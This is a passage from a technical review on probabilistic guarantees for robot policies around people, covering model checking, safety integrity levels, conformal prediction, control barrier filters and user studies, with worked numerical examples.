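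A shorter policy is easier for people to review. Volk and colleagues turned the policy for their fruit game into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first tree had 15 layers and was of little use. They then added questions about which fruit was most plentiful and searched for a policy that a small tree could express. Within a minute, the software found one that amounts to picking the fruit with the most pieces left. An engineer could check this rule by reading it, but couldn't do the same with a table of 22,500 states.

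### What a safety assessor can use

Safety standards often include numerical requirements, such as safety integrity levels (SILs), which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how probabilistic model checking can help assess SILs. An early study checked two airbag system designs against the relevant standards and identified what caused the violations.

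*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a robot that drives through strawberry tunnels at night. The robot treats the plants with ultraviolet light, which controls mildew but damages human eyes. The most dangerous situation is a person approaching from the side while the robot changes rows. The model counts anyone who comes within 3 metres at that time as injured, which is a cautious assumption.

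The model is a Markov chain with separate parts for the person, the robot and the detection system. The researchers drew these parts as diagrams. Software then translated the diagrams into PRISM's language and ran PRISM 229 times with different settings. A person who is determined to reach the robot moves closer with probability 1 at each stage. For someone aware of the risk, the probability is 0.5 for each of the two outer zones and 0.3 for the dangerous one. The researchers chose these values rather than measuring them.

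They compared three detection systems:

| Detection system | Detects a person beyond 7 m | Detects a person at 3–7 m | Reported risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or broken | 0 | 0 | – |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 times |
| High-performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 times |

Greater awareness also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level. This comparison is probably the most useful result for an assessor early in design, because it suggests spending money on better sensors before better warnings. The ranking may hold even if the exact probabilities are wrong, and the designer can test this by varying them.

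Adam and colleagues equate the two risk reductions with SIL 1 and SIL 2. Under IEC 61508, the general standard they refer to, a safety function that acts on demand reaches SIL 1 if it reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 2 if the factor is 100 to 1,000. Both systems are therefore at the bottom of their level, so a slightly worse detector would not reach it. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop and test the system, and a calculated probability cannot meet those requirements.

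An assessor should also check which time steps the formula covers. It specifies the probability that, at one particular time step, the person is in the dangerous zone while the robot is changing rows. The probability that this happens at any time during a night's work is at least as high and may be much higher. The formula would give that probability if it allowed any time step up to the end of the night's work.

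Each important input then needs evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses at most 1 per cent of people, engineers need 299 independent trials without a miss. Two independent checks that each miss 1 per cent of people would both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If a dirty lens affects both checks, they could both miss a person once in 100 cases, and the result will be wrong unless the model includes this shared cause.

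The applicable standard depends on the type of robot. Adam and colleagues refer to ISO 18497 for highly automated farm machines, while ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. In either case, the assessor has to convert a probability per task into a rate per hour. If a policy leads to a collision in 1 per cent of crossings and the robot makes 20 crossings an hour, there will be one collision every five hours on average. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so such a policy cannot serve as the safety function.

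The probability still helps in designing a separate emergency stop, because it shows how often the stop will have to act. If the stop fails once in 1,000 times, there will be one collision in 5,000 hours, provided that the stop does not fail for the same reasons as the policy. An assessor can use this calculation to decide how reliable the stop must be, or whether the designer should first find a policy that needs the stop less often.

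## How the guarantee fails when people behave differently

The probability computed for a policy holds only if the person behaves in a way the human model allows. A model with open choices or probability ranges covers many possible people. Each way of making the open choices, combined with each set of probabilities within the ranges, is one instance of the model. The guarantee is the policy's lowest success probability over all instances, so it covers anyone who matches one of them. Junges and colleagues describe their sidewalk policies as robust against both the random and the open part of the person's behaviour.

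If a person matches no instance, the true success probability may be lower than the guarantee. Designers should expect some mismatch. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) point out in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that many synthesis methods assume perfect models of the robot and its environment, an assumption that does not hold in practice.

How far the true success probability can fall below the guarantee depends on the size of the mismatch and the length of the task. Suppose that in every situation, some allowed distribution gives every set of movements a probability within ε of the true one. Then, if the person makes k movements, the true success probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k below the guarantee. With ε = 0.01 and 30 movements, this is 0.26, so a robot with a guaranteed success probability of 0.99 could have a true one of 0.73. The loss is this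 large only if every deviation leads to a failure.

### People who react to the robot

At the doorway with two steps left, the software chose to wait once and then go, with a success probability of 0.9. The calculation used a probability of 0.2 that a person who is still there steps in, whatever the robot has done. But a waiting robot may look as if it is giving way. If waiting raises the probability of stepping in to 0.5, "wait, then go" succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 for going at once. In that case, the software has chosen the worse policy, and the success probability it computed is too high. Waiting is the worse choice whenever it raises the probability of stepping in above 0.4.

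More data would not reveal the problem if all of it came from encounters with a robot that never waited. The designer has to include in the state whether the robot has already waited, and estimate the probability that the person steps in separately for each case. Value iteration then produces a policy that goes at once with two steps left. With three steps left the policy still waits, but its success probability is 0.875 instead of 0.95. The new estimate requires recordings of people near a waiting robot, so someone has to try out waiting before the software can assess it.

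Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). A car's safe plan depends on how pedestrians behave, which in turn depends on the car's plan. Their solution extends conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns observed prediction errors into a safety margin.

In its basic form, the method predicts a path for each of, say, 99 recorded pedestrians and measures the largest distance at any moment between each one's actual and predicted positions. It takes the 95th smallest of these distances as a radius. The next pedestrian will stay within this radius of the predicted path with probability at least 0.95, and the car plans to keep clear of the whole area. This works for any distribution of errors, but the new pedestrian must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning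 that the order in which they appeared does not affect the probabilities. This condition fails if a new plan changes how people walk.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore change the plan in rounds:

1. Start with a radius known to be safe, such as 2 metres, and compute a plan for it.
2. Carry out the plan many times and calculate a new radius from the observed errors.
3. Add a margin for how much people might change their behaviour in response to the next plan.
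4. Compute the next plan with the resulting radius, and repeat.

The margin is a constant β times the largest difference between the old and new control commands. Suppose the observed radius is 1.2 metres, people's paths shift by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s² of change in the car's acceleration, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s². The margin is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres, and the new radius is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 metres. The car can drive less cautiously than in the first round, but it cannot change its plan too much at once.

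For a success probability of 0.95 and 95 per cent confidence in each round's calibration, the formula needs at least 600 encounters to give a finite radius. With 1,000 encounters, the radius is the 989th smallest error, so it still depends on the most unusual pedestrians.

The method also assumes that a small change in the robot's movement causes only a small change in the person's. This is reasonable for someone who drifts sideways as a car approaches, but doubtful for someone at the kerb who either waits or crosses, because a slightly slower car may be enough to make them step out. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the method in case studies of a car near a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. A designer who wants to use it near real people needs evidence for β, which errors observed under a single plan cannot provide.

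### Habits that a softmax misses

The sidewalk model draws each movement afresh from a softmax distribution, so a person's past choices don't affect their next one, but real people have habits. Suppose half of all people usually pass an obstacle on the right and half on the left, and everyone keeps to their usual side 90 per cent of the time. A model that gives each side a probability of 0.5 is correct for a single encounter with a stranger. But if a robot always passes on the right, the model gives a 3 per cent chance of five conflicts in a row with the same person, when the true chance is 30 per cent.

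Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested for this weakness using recordings of people. In their example, a commuter has taken a slightly longer route for four days. A softmax model with known rewards still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because under such a model past choices give no information about future ones.

An alternative model applies the softmax to whole policies instead of single choices. A person has a policy π with probability proportional to e^(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average total reward and β is the inverse temperature. Each person keeps their policy, so every observed action gives evidence about it. In the obstacle example, after someone passes on the right once, the probability that they will do so again rises from 0.5 to 0.82. After they do so twice, it rises to 0.89.

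There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy. The training rewarded policies that did well at the task and differed from one another. They then simulated thousands of runs with these policies and trained a second network to predict the simulated person's next action from everything that person had done so far. This method needs no recordings of people if the designer knows what people are trying to achieve.

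The test data came from Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen, and it adapted to each player within a game lasting less than three minutes. Players often repeated the same inefficient move when they returned to the same situation, but the softmax model continued to treat that move as unlikely.

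This is strong evidence that a softmax can fail badly, but the sidewalk model may still be better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' walking model clearly beat random guessing. Its weights came from people's walks, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan took the rewards from the rules of the game. Personal habits may also matter less when walking around a few objects than when sharing a kitchen.

Better predictions also helped a simulated robot. Laidlaw and Dragan tested different robot policies with a simulated partner trained on human play, but not with real people. Policies based on the new model did consistently better than those based on the softmax. Surprisingly, policies that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as policies that could not. The researchers suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train.

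*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to the softmax by letting β vary from state to state. A person may choose almost perfectly on an empty path and almost at random in a crowd, and a single β for both would overestimate their consistency in the crowd. This change is easy to add to a model checker's input because the software already calculates the softmax separately for each state. But it does not represent habits, because the person still makes a fresh choice every time.

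To model habits, a designer could pick a few typical policies and treat the person's policy as a hidden trait, which turns the model into a POMDP. The guarantee would then cover people who keep to one of those policies, but not someone who changes sides after a near miss.

### Behaviour that changes after data collection

A human model that is accurate when the designer builds it can be wrong a year later because people have got used to the robot, a new department has moved into the building, or the corridor has become a shortcut to the canteen. If the probability that a person leaves the doorway falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the three-step policy fails in 8.5 per cent of attempts instead of 5 per cent.

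The robot can check for such changes by counting how many people leave within one step. If only 35 of the next 100 people do, the old value of 0.5 is hard to defend, because a count that low would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time if the value were still correct. The designer can then estimate the probability again and recompute the policy.

Very small samples make this kind of updating unreliable. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that learns how likely a person is to complete each step of a task. The robot then either takes over risky steps or prepares for a failure, for example by fetching a mop before someone carries a glass of water. It gets its initial probabilities from ten simulated trials of each task and refines them in later trials.

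When making toast, the person walks to the kitchen with probability 0.8, picks up the bread with probability 0.625 and puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. These values match counts of 8 out of 10, 5 out of 8 and 3 out of 5. If they come from such counts, the last is based on only five cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0 to 1. Probabilities estimated from so few cases can be a starting point for learning, but they can't support a guarantee.

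Recomputation can also respond to what one person is doing now. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, simulate a robot that patrols a home to check on a frail resident. The map has 30 locations, and each connection between them has a probability that the robot gets through, stays where it is for the moment, or fails for good. Before each journey, the software goes through these steps:

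1. Predict the resident's path, on the assumption that they take the shortest route to their destination.
2. Lower the success probability of connections where the resident and the robot could get in each other's way.
3. Find the robot's shortest route and its most reliable route on this adjusted map.
4. Use PRISM to calculate the success probability of both, and take the better one.

The model checker evaluates only two given routes, because Hamilton and colleagues considered that computing a full policy while the robot is operating would take too much computation. In their example, the robot's original route had a 97 per cent chance of success. This fell to 40 per cent because the resident's predicted path crossed the route, and the software found another route with a chance of about 96 per cent.

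They then made the simulated resident less predictable, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran a patrol with seven tasks 25,000 times at each level. If the resident was in the way, the robot could ask them to move to one of four resting places:

| Unpredictability | Successful missions | Missions with a request to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 24% |

A mission failed if the robot broke down or had to stand still for ten steps in a row. It stood still whenever its next move had a success probability below 0.9, which happened most often when the resident was in the middle of the home and could go in several directions. Some unpredictability helped in these cases because the resident was more likely to move away. Missions with five requests succeeded 3 per cent of the time with a fully predictable resident, but 83 per cent of the time at an unpredictability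 level of 0.3.

These results still assume a resident who does what the robot asks and then takes the shortest route. A person with a cognitive impairment, one of the intended users, may do neither. Recomputation also changes what the guarantee refers to. The figure of 96 per cent covers the rest of the journey and is correct if the latest prediction is correct. It replaces the earlier figure of 97 per cent, which turned out to be wrong. To give one probability for the whole mission in advance, the designer would have to model how predictions fail and how the robot responds. Each new route is also a change of policy, and people may react to it.

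### Movement that the grid hides

The sidewalk model counts a collision only when the robot and the person occupy the same cell. Suppose the robot moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the person then moves diagonally from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the cell the robot has just left. They never share a cell, so the model counts this as safe. But if both move at the same time and at constant speed, their centres come within 0.45 cell widths of each other. With cells one metre wide, a robot and a person who each extend 25 centimetres from their centres would collide.

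The grid also fixes the person's speed. The modelled person moves exactly one cell per turn, so they walk 1.4 times as fast diagonally as straight ahead and can never stop. No instance of the model describes someone who stops to look at a phone or someone who runs. A designer can let the person stand still or move two cells in a turn, and can count being in neighbouring cells as a collision. Both changes lower the computed probability and make the policy more cautious.

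A safety filter can handle the finer movement instead. It leaves the robot's ordinary controller in charge and changes a command only if the command would violate a safety condition. A common type uses a control barrier function, a number h that is at least 0 as long as the robot is safe. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use

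h = d² − 1

where d is the distance between robot and person in metres. The filter requires that h never falls faster than h per second. At a distance of 2 metres, the two may approach each other at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.2 metres the limit is 0.18, and at 1 metre they may not get any closer. An additional allowance covers movement between the controller's decisions, which are 0.1 seconds apart.

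The distance also depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict. Gonzales and colleagues therefore add a margin λ to the condition and set it by conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits the average size of errors rather than their frequency. They simulate many encounters, compare the predicted and actual values of the safety condition, and choose the smallest λ for which the error exceeds the margin by no more than 0.01 on average. They weight errors by time step, giving the most recent the greatest weight. A small neural network then learns to predict the right margin from the positions, distance and time, so the robot keeps further away when the person is hard to predict.

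They tested this in 500 simulated runs through a crowd and 100 head-on encounters with one person:

| Filter | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: goal reached | One person: collisions | One person: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

The adaptive margin gives by far the best compromise, but the robot still violated the safety condition at a rate of 53.2 per cent in the crowd, against a target of 99 per cent safety. Gonzales and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the neural network's imperfect estimates.

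Another possible reason is that the algorithm as printed uses λ alone, while the proof adds a further margin. This margin is needed to get 99 per cent from an average excess of 0.01, because that average does not by itself limit how often large errors occur. The margin is 0.01/0.01 = 1, or more if the data drift. With it, the robot would have to stop approaching at 1.41 metres even if λ were 0.

The guarantee also covers only one time step, whereas the sidewalk policy's 99 per cent covers the whole crossing. A head-on encounter lasts 80 steps, so if each step may fail with probability 0.01, the probability of a failure during the encounter may be as high as 0.8.

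The filter assumes that errors in predicting people's behaviour will be similar during use and calibration, or will change only gradually. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will perform worse if behaviour shifts. Their crowd model learned from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so its simulated people can respond to the robot only as they would to another pedestrian.

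Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, apply a similar idea to a robot arm working near a person's hand. A neural network predicts where the palm will be and how uncertain the prediction is, and the distance the arm must keep from the hand grows with that uncertainty. They tested the filter on a real arm, first with an artificial hand moved by a second robot, to repeat each movement exactly, and then with people. They report an order-of-magnitude improvement over existing filters. The filter depends on the network's uncertainty estimate being high when its predictions are poor, which is hardest to achieve for movements unlike any in its training data.

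A computed policy can choose the route while a filter adjusts the steering. However, a filter that often stops the robot can make it miss its deadline, so the designer has to include these stops in the model or measure how often they occur.

### Caution that leaves the robot stuck

Leaving the person's behaviour entirely open would avoid most of these errors, but the guaranteed success probability at the doorway drops to 0. Similarly, the fixed margin in the test with one person prevented every collision, but the robot reached its goal in only 14 per cent of runs. Busellato and colleagues also observe that robots planning for the worst case brake unnecessarily and stall.

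Permissive policies, which the rescue robot used to cover uncertain preferences, can also keep a robot moving without predicting the person. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compute one set of rules for the robot and another for the person. If both follow their rules, the robot is certain to fulfil its task. The person's rules exclude no run in which the robot fulfils its task.

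There are three types of rule. The first forbids certain actions, and the second allows certain actions only a limited number of times. The third says that if a situation keeps recurring, the person or robot must keep choosing one of certain helpful actions in it. At the doorway, for example, a rule of the third type would require a person who keeps returning to the doorway to keep leaving it. The rule does not specify when they have to leave or how likely they are to do so.

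While running, the robot chooses at random among the actions its rules allow. If one choice makes no progress because of what the person is doing, the robot will try another when the same situation recurs. It also counts how often the person breaks their rules. When the rate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the person for a helpful action until the rate drops. It always warns about forbidden actions.

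In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a person and the robot took turns placing or removing blocks on a board of nine squares. The robot had to repeatedly reach a state where at least four squares were filled and no two filled squares were side by side. The person wanted to fill a diagonal. These goals are compatible because filling the diagonal and the other two corners satisfies the robot's task. A robot committed in advance to a different pattern could have spent the whole game undoing the person's moves while the person undid the robot's. The model had about 7,000 states, and computing the rules took 6 seconds.

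A larger test used Overcooked, with about 68,000 states and 3 minutes of computation. The robot and a simulated person each had a recipe that the other did not know:

- When both wanted soup with three onions, they always succeeded and the robot never had to ask for anything.
- When the robot wanted at least two onions and the person at most two, the person's recipe was always satisfied. With frequent requests, up to 95 per cent of runs satisfied both recipes, and even with few requests the robot's recipe was satisfied in more than 70 per cent.
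- When the robot wanted three onions and the person two, no soup could satisfy both. With a threshold of 0.07, they ended up taking turns, and each got the right soup about half the time.

The guarantee assumes that the person eventually follows the robot's requests. Someone who ignores the display, or has a good reason to refuse, can block the robot indefinitely. Even if the person cooperates, the guarantee includes no probability or deadline. A hospital could rely on the robot to keep getting through the doorway, but not to do so within six steps. To calculate a probability or deadline, the designer would still need a model of human behaviour, but one of how often and how quickly people comply, which is simpler than a model of how they walk.

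### Studies with human participants

The most direct test of a guarantee is to let people encounter a robot that follows the computed policy and compare its success rate with the computed probability. Very few studies have tested synthesised policies with human participants. A search turned up only two that asked participants to evaluate what the software had produced, and in both, people judged pictures. In one, an online study by Chen and colleagues, 100 people compared routes drawn on a map.

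The other study, by Elfar and colleagues, involved a drone that an attacker may lead off course with false position data. The operator checks the drone's position by comparing its camera picture with a map, which 36 participants did 641 times. They compared the pattern of roads in 59 per cent of attempts and made errors in 15 per cent of those. In the other attempts they relied on terrain or landmarks and made errors 19 to 20 per cent of the time.

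The researchers also had people rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places. They used the ratings to train a model that predicts how likely an operator is to get a check right at a given location. They put the predictions into a game between the drone and the attacker, and PRISM-games computed where the drone should fly and when it should ask for a check. The results suggest that timing matters a great deal, because the longer the drone flies without a check, the less likely the next one is to be correct. Against the worst possible attack, the drone needs more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target.

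To evaluate the policy, Elfar and colleagues showed participants a picture of the intended location and two pictures of places where an attacked drone might be, one from the shortest route and one from the safest. Participants had to choose the place they would be less likely to confuse with the intended one. One group more often chose the picture from the safest route, as the model predicted. The other group showed no significant difference. Its members said they had too little time to look at both pictures and mostly picked the one at the upper right.

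That failure is informative because an operator would face time pressure during an attack, and the model left out workload. But the experiment tested only whether the safest route leads past more distinctive places. Nobody flew a mission with the computed policy, so the study provides no success rate to compare with the computed probability.

Other researchers have used robots with computed policies around people without making this comparison. These robots include the service robots in Vienna and England, the arm that played tic-tac-toe and the arm that placed blocks.

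A useful test can be small. Suppose a policy has a computed failure probability of 1 per cent, and 50 different people each cross the robot's path once in a setting where a collision would be harmless. If three or more crossings fail, the computed figure is very probably too low, because that many failures would occur only 1.4 per cent of the time if it were correct. If the true failure probability is 10 per cent, the test has an 89 per cent chance of revealing the error. Fifty crossings without a failure would not confirm the 1 per cent figure, because that result is also compatible with a failure probability of nearly 6 per cent.
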